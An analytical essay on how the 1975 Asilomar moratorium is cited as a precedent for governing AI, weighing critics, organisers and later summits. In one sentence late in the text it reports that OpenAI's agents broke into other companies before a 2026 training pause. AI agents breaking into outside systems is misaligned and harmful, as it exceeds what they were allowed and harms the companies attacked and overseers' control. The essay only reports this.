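Rogers's main point was that people had quickly begun using a narrow technical worry to raise much wider ones. Mentioning the patent, the four levels of containment and the excluded topics would not have weakened it. Blizovsky's lesson rests on what happened in Cambridge, and would still hold if he had got the guest list wrong. Chehadé's lesson changes a good deal once government's role is included. In his account, scientists write the rules while governments wait in reserve. But the biologists hurried to agree because they feared legislation, and their rules gained force because a government agency imposed them on the laboratories it funded.

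People who cite the biologists as proof that competitors can hold back seem to need only two facts, that there was a moratorium and that researchers called it. But whether AI companies could do the same depends on why the biologists were able to hold back.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) think the AI race is less like the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described than like a "stag hunt", a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so they go after hares only when they stop trusting each other. In the AI race, the stag is enough time to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by pressing on.

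If this is right, AI companies need reassurance more than punishment, and the biologists are a more helpful example than they would be if the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma. The biologists had published what they were asking of each other, and anyone who ignored the moratorium would probably have had trouble publishing the results.

AI companies can train models in private. According to Landemore and Tang, reassurance would require both verification and a witness whom every side trusts. In September 2026, within hours of hearing Amodei promise to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, but Landemore and Tang doubt that this is enough. The companies would engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival, and especially a rival government, would have little reason to believe the results. The biologists of 1975 had no real equivalent of the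 second race that Landemore and Tang describe, in which the US and Chinese governments each fear being the first to slow down.

A speaker's point may depend on only one feature of 1975, but the speaker can still mislead people by leaving out what made that feature possible. "Scientists once stopped voluntarily" is accurate, but as advice to AI companies it is incomplete unless the speaker adds that the field was small, the pause was short and the scientists depended on public money.

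### What the nuclear analogy suggests about Asilomar

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found that "the nuclear analogy", like the Asilomar comparison, covered many different things, from scientists' early warnings about the atomic bomb to arms control treaties and the regulation of power stations. Critics often object that AI is too different because it is software with thousands of uses, private companies develop it, and inspectors would find it harder to detect than uranium. Hatz answered that authors use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on close similarity.

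One of these is to borrow concepts. Cold War strategists developed detailed theories of deterrence, and some authors have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that no country would try to seize a decisive lead in AI if its rivals could sabotage its systems. Asilomar has supplied far fewer concepts. The best example is probably the 2025 entreaty's proposal to grade AI models in biology by risk, based on laboratory safety levels. But this only works if someone can rank the models by danger and restrict the dangerous ones, so borrowing the concept still depends on the two cases being similar.

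Writers also draw warnings from nuclear history. Hatz cites work showing that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Its author concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Differences between the two fields can also be instructive, such as when a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

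Asilomar works well as a warning. Blue and Hogan use it to warn against letting experts decide for everyone, and the organisers of the 2025 anniversary summit seem to have taken that criticism seriously. According to Cernea Clark, they deliberately widened the guest list. They could learn from Berg's list without copying it. But a warning has to include the unflattering facts, and these make up three of the four features that the seven texts about the biologists most often omit: the limited agenda, the public disputes and the patent.

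Hatz's remaining purpose is to widen the range of policies that people will consider. In the 1940s, serious people proposed handing control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The proposals failed, but they make it easier to suggest something equally ambitious for AI. The moratorium can do the same on a smaller scale, and it actually happened, though anyone who cites it should remember how small it was. Chehadé and Hadjiargyrou both called for urgent action, but neither cited the moratorium.

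Hatz's argument therefore holds reasonably well when Asilomar is used as a warning or to widen the options, and less well when it is used as a source of concepts. It doesn't support Chehadé, who called the older scientists' approach a "blueprint", or Hadjiargyrou, who wanted AI companies to model their rules on the biologists' rules, because Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires close similarity. She also reviewed only research that examined nuclear history or theory in some depth, whereas most of the texts in the table give 1975 a few paragraphs or less.

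She also noticed that early authors mostly wrote about the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control the bomb, while more recent ones have often turned to the inspectors, regulators and treaties that came later. The use of Asilomar shows no real parallel to this shift, as people who cite it usually stop at the vote in 1975 or the guidelines of 1976. The NIH committee was still judging individual experiments long afterwards. In 1990, according to the *Quartz* article, the committee considered whether to extend a study that put a marker gene into cancer patients. Governments that want to supervise AI may have more to learn from those years of case-by-case decisions than from the four days at Asilomar.

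## What the story led people to expect

Most people who cite the 1975 meeting end their account at the vote, so the story becomes one of scientists seeing a danger and dealing with it. J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University thinks scientists have learned from this story to see themselves as the natural judges of their own technology. Paul Berg, the meeting's chief organiser, came to defend the guidelines as a success, but he doubted that a similar meeting could resolve most later controversies.

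### Hurlbut's case against the story

In an essay for *Science* in January 2025, Hurlbut called the meeting a "near-mythic" precedent. As people usually tell it, scientists who govern themselves win the public's trust and secure the benefits of their technology for everyone. Hurlbut accepted that this may work for a while, since the public goes along and the scientists keep their autonomy, but he argued that it has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

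He had written about the subject before, in *Remembering the Future*, a book chapter on science, law and the legacy of Asilomar. He also made the argument in 2015 with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology that called the remembered version of the meeting "Asilomar-in-memory". In their account, scientists begin by narrowing the question to the risks they know best, which in 1975 meant an organism escaping from a laboratory. Everyone else then has to defer to them. When people later raise wider questions, scientists dismiss these as a failure to understand the science. But the essay says studies of such controversies have repeatedly found that opponents simply had different ideas about how to live with the technology.

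Hurlbut and his co-authors take their main evidence from the long fight over genetically modified crops. The biologists of 1975 did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. Containment rules were therefore little help once companies wanted to plant such crops, and American activists had to sue to get the environmental reviews that the law already required. Boycotts, wrecked test plots and a World Trade Organization case followed. Hurlbut and his colleagues interpret these conflicts as citizens reopening the questions that the biologists had left out. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), had similarly described the meeting as being about "the means, not the ends".

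They also deny that the biologists won the public's trust in 1975. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Biologists then had to keep adding oversight. When James Watson became the first director of the Human Genome Project, he set aside money for research on its ethical and social implications, partly so that nobody could call him a closet eugenicist. Institutions working with human embryonic stem cells later set up special committees to supervise the research. The co-authors argue that scientists would not have needed this extra oversight if self-regulation had earned lasting trust.

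The claim about narrowing the question is well supported, since the organisers admitted to doing it, but the claim about distrust is harder to establish. The meeting preceded both modified crops and genetically engineered medicines, and the three co-authors acknowledge that biomedicine gained more acceptance. Berg told Discover he was amazed that people took drugs made in engineered bacteria but worried about modified food. Something other than the meeting must explain much of that difference. Disputes over patents, trade and the power of seed companies would probably have broken out whatever the biologists had discussed in 1975.

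Hurlbut and his co-authors favoured a slower process than a summit, one that the US National Research Council had proposed in 1996, in which experts and the public keep returning to their original questions and revise them as they learn more. They also wanted refusal to be a possible outcome. Their example was a 2011 report by Germany's national ethics council on testing embryos before implantation, in which 11 members recommended a complete ban and 13 would have allowed the tests under strict conditions.

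### Campos's two essays

Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning of the 2025 summit, published *Invoking Asilomar* in *Science* in the same week as Hurlbut's essay. Hurlbut criticises one dominant story, but Campos described three at the summit, and Cernea Clark calls these competing narratives. If they do compete, people learn little from a call for "another Asilomar" until the speaker says which story they mean.

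Campos most wants people to remember how uncertain the participants were. In an interview with Distillations he described AI as "super powerful and potentially hazardous", as recombinant DNA had seemed. He wanted to "recover the feeling of that moment", when the science was unsettled and highly trained people disagreed and changed their minds. Watson, for example, signed the 1974 letter but was opposing restrictions by the following February. People who hear the standard story now miss this uncertainty because they know that the danger was slight. Campos's point is a good correction, but it is less helpful to someone planning a meeting, who has to decide whom to invite and what to put to a vote.

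Campos's 2026 essay, *Recombining Representation*, moves from Asilomar to the hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, where a protester held a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" According to Rice University, Campos uses the hearing to ask who has standing to shape a powerful technology, and he thinks people today weigh the promise and risks of AI in much the same way.

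*A Controversy On Tape*, a German-language history of the interviews Weiner collected about the controversy, warns that Cambridge has become a myth too. In histories of science, Asilomar stands for self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge for participation and openness. Weiner wanted his interviews to disprove the myth that science is neutral, but they indirectly helped to create the myth of Cambridge. Using Cambridge instead of Asilomar as the model for AI might not lead to very different rules, since the Cambridge residents ended up adopting much the same ones that the NIH's scientific advisers had drafted.

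### Berg's defence of the guidelines

Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), gave the fullest defence of the meeting on its twentieth anniversary, in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. They wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium, and that scientists had since done millions of experiments, many inconceivable in 1975, with no documented hazard to public health. They conceded that the people who had seen no risk at all had almost certainly been right.

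Berg and Singer praised the way the guidelines had changed, but did not argue that they had averted a disaster. The NIH had started with strict rules that banned some experiments, then relaxed them as scientists learned more. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. Berg and Singer contrasted this with environmental regulation, where officials sometimes act only after obvious harm, or keep strict rules long after a risk has proved minimal. They thought other fields should copy the biologists' approach.

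This is a better argument than the safety record, which might have been just as good without any rules. But the biologists' task was relatively easy because nearly all the new evidence was reassuring. If a technology grew more dangerous, regulators would have to tighten the rules just as readily, and the history of recombinant DNA is little evidence of whether they would.

Berg and Singer also admitted that one part of the system, government regulation, had not adapted. Because the early debate had concentrated on the novelty of the technique, agencies judged its products by special criteria, and in 1995 modified plants still faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred ones. Berg and Singer called this scientifically indefensible and blamed widespread scientific illiteracy. Hurlbut and his co-authors would presumably reply that the biologists had never discussed crops with the public.

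Berg and Singer explained that the participants left out ethics because they were short of time and the applications were still too speculative to discuss. In *Discover*, Berg called criticism of the omission legitimate.

Their claim that the scientists' openness and caution helped to avoid restrictive national legislation was weaker. *Pathogen Security*, an article on biosecurity, makes the same claim and cites the 1975 meeting to argue for codes of conduct instead of new laws. But members of Congress introduced 16 bills after the meeting. Berg spent much of the next few years lobbying against restrictions, and in 1977 he wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Kennedy dropped his own bill under pressure from scientists, and the feared harms did not appear. The meeting may have helped to prevent restrictive laws, but lobbying and reassuring evidence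 probably did more.

Berg became prouder of the meeting as he got older. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Making Science Public criticizes both the 1975 and 2025 meetings but agrees with him that the first one left something lasting, the biosafety levels that laboratories still use.

### Whether a simplified precedent can help

Even an incomplete story may prompt people to do something useful. When Berg was preparing for the 1975 meeting, he looked for a precedent. He read Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb and the 1967 treaty on outer space, but found nothing that fitted. Later scientists have been able to cite his meeting as a precedent. One of the four non-scientists who attended it wrote in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that "Asilomar" had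 become shorthand for the social responsibility of science. A longer extract on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society describes the moratorium as unprecedented, "but it worked". People who believe that scientists never hold back can learn from this that some did, even if they haven't heard about Stanford's patent application.

Some good habits also lasted, and people can benefit from them without knowing details of the 1975 meeting such as how the vote went. *Governing with public engagement*, an article on editing the human genome, traces two of these habits to the guidelines and committees that followed the meeting. Researchers test gene therapies in the laboratory and in animals before trying them on people, even when a patient is dying, and they give the public a chance to review new uses.

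The best example in AI is the protein designers, who used the 1975 conference as their model and made at least one promise that a colleague could check. Like the biologists, they had a narrow subject, so the simplified story did not mislead them much.

Critics can oversimplify the precedent too. *Scientific slop*, an article about generative AI in genomics, says that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively". It compares the biologists' narrow focus on laboratory containment with current rules on AI in research, which deal with individual manuscripts and miss the systems through which bad information spreads. That comparison is reasonable, but the article also says that biologists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade because of competitive pressure. Competition may have played a part, but by early 1978 Berg had also collected more than 250 studies that showed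 no sign of harm. The NIH made its first substantial cuts to the restrictions that year and moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980.

### Berg's doubts about another Asilomar

In 2008 Berg asked in *Nature* whether a conference like Asilomar could help with the controversies of the day, including fetal tissue, embryonic stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. He thought that trying to reach consensus on them would end in acrimony. Evilutionary Biologist's *Asilomar '75* (2008), which quotes Berg's list, also opposes another conference, but mainly because the blogger considered the dangers exaggerated.

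Berg had been blunter in *Discover*, saying that people facing a contentious issue always asked for another Asilomar, as if it were a "magic mechanism for resolving problems". The biologists had needed to deal only with safety, and he saw no way to hold such a meeting with people who believed that a fertilised egg was a person and that destroying an early embryo was murder. Grace reports that someone tried an Asilomar-like process for stem-cell research, and that it apparently failed because the main disagreements were not scientific.

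By Berg's reasoning, an Asilomar for AI would be more likely to succeed on questions researchers can at least partly test, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, than on questions such as how much work people should hand over to machines.

However, Berg himself contributed to the standard story. In the 2008 essay, he wrote that scientists had called for "a worldwide moratorium on the work", although his 1974 letter had asked them to defer only certain experiments. Journalists later made the same mistake.

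### The expectation that one meeting can settle the matter

Chehadé expressed this hope most clearly in 2024, when he proposed that one small conference of independent scientists should write the rules for AI. The 2017 conference on AI had already been the nearest thing to a test of this idea. Six years later its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause, so it evidently did not think the conference had settled much.

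The outcome was similar for gene editing. After the 2015 letter to *Science*, the US national academies of sciences and medicine planned an international summit. *Governing with public engagement* describes the decade that followed as one of "waves of position papers and governance reports".

The 1975 meeting did not settle things. Norton Zinder, who signed the 1974 letter, recalled that none of the scientists had realised what would follow. The organisers of the April 2026 meeting on AI and weapons had more modest expectations, since they described it as the start of a process.

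### The expectation that a halt comes first

Greely made a moratorium part of his definition of an Asilomar, and in October 2026 the radio reporter Fountain asked whether AI leaders could follow the biologists in slowing down. So far they have not done so as a group. The laboratories did not stop for the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but it acted alone and only after its agents had broken into other companies. Amodei's call for pacing that autumn explicitly excluded a halt. *Distillations* says that nobody has replicated the biologists' show of unity in the 50 years since.

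Most people who borrowed the Asilomar name or site for AI copied the meeting and left out the moratorium. The AAAI panel of 2009, the conference of 2017, the protein designers' summit of 2023 and the weapons meeting of 2026 all went ahead without one. That is understandable, because holding a conference requires giving up much less than halting work does.

But the halt had also helped the biologists agree. They wanted to resume their experiments, and doing so without rules would have meant defying their colleagues. Participants in the AI meetings could return to work whether or not they agreed on anything.

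### The expectation that experts can agree

Many participants arrived at the 2025 summit hoping to match the biologists of 1975, but they left without a joint statement. In his entreaty, Kong remembers feeling "the weight of history" and wondering whether the group could make "a similar contribution" to the next 50 years of biotechnology.

Experts have agreed in other cases. The participants in 2017 agreed on AI principles, but the principles required very little of them. The protein designers made more definite promises, but they all worked in one field. The biologists also had a narrow subject, and even they were less united than people tend to remember. According to Grace, Joshua Lederberg joined Watson and Cohen in voting against the final statement.

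According to Making Science Public, the 27 entreaties of 2025 may be more honest than one text claiming a consensus that never existed, but "a chorus is much harder to hold to account". Organisers who expect agreement also face a practical difficulty, because the easiest way to get it is to weaken the text until nobody objects.

### The expectation that agreement becomes binding

Haydon called the 1975 meeting the protein designers' explicit model and expected funders and publishers to help put the commitments into practice. But ten months later, a follow-up workshop was still producing recommendations. The 2017 principles have also remained voluntary.

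The biologists at Asilomar could not bind anyone by voting. Making Science Public compares the NIH's later action to someone adjourning a meeting, which works only if the speaker has the authority to do it. The NIH had that authority over the laboratories it funded, and it probably kept at least some of it. *Pathogen Security* describes its guidelines as governing all recombinant DNA work at institutions that receive federal money for it, although *Distillations* reports that they became non-mandatory in 1981.

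Towns went further than the NIH. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology in the Boston area, found that local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied even as fears about it faded. University scientists resented outside rules, especially from local officials with no technical training. Some biotechnology companies and their investors welcomed the laws because they made business more predictable, although people who tell the standard story usually present the avoidance of legislation as part of the biologists' success. The companies' support for these laws may be a better precedent for Amodei's proposals for AI legislation than the 1975 vote, although the companies accepted rules that towns had written rather than proposing their own.

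### How much the story itself caused

The best evidence of influence comes from organisers who named the 1975 meeting as their model, as Haydon did. *Trust in Science* reports that the gene-editing scientists of 2015 also referred to that meeting, calling it the "original discussions". McElheny noticed that they had prepared their letter at a small gathering in Napa, California, much as Berg's committee had met in David Baltimore's office in 1974. But Berg and Baltimore signed both letters and were drawing on their own experience, so this case is weak evidence of how the story affects people who know it only second-hand.

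The evidence for AI is thinner. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the institute commissioned Grace's study partly to check "whether that basic story is true", so at least one organisation took the precedent seriously enough to investigate it. The 2017 conference, however, was a sequel to one in Puerto Rico and would very likely have been held elsewhere if Asilomar had been unavailable. The pause letter cited other precedents, and the employees' statement of 2026 cited none. Commercial competition is enough to explain why laboratories kept training larger models, whatever their leaders believed about 1975.

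The 2025 summit is the clearest exception, since nobody would have held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting without the first one. The story also affected how people judged the summit. Kosmehl (2025) came back disappointed, and Blue and Hogan (2024) had already measured the 2017 conference against the biologists' meeting. These critics had good reason to make the comparison, because the organisers had chosen the biologists' site and, in 2025, their name. But some critics expected more than the biologists had done. Bossu criticised the 2025 participants for not suggesting a moratorium like the one in the 1970s, but the biologists had voted at Asilomar to end theirs.
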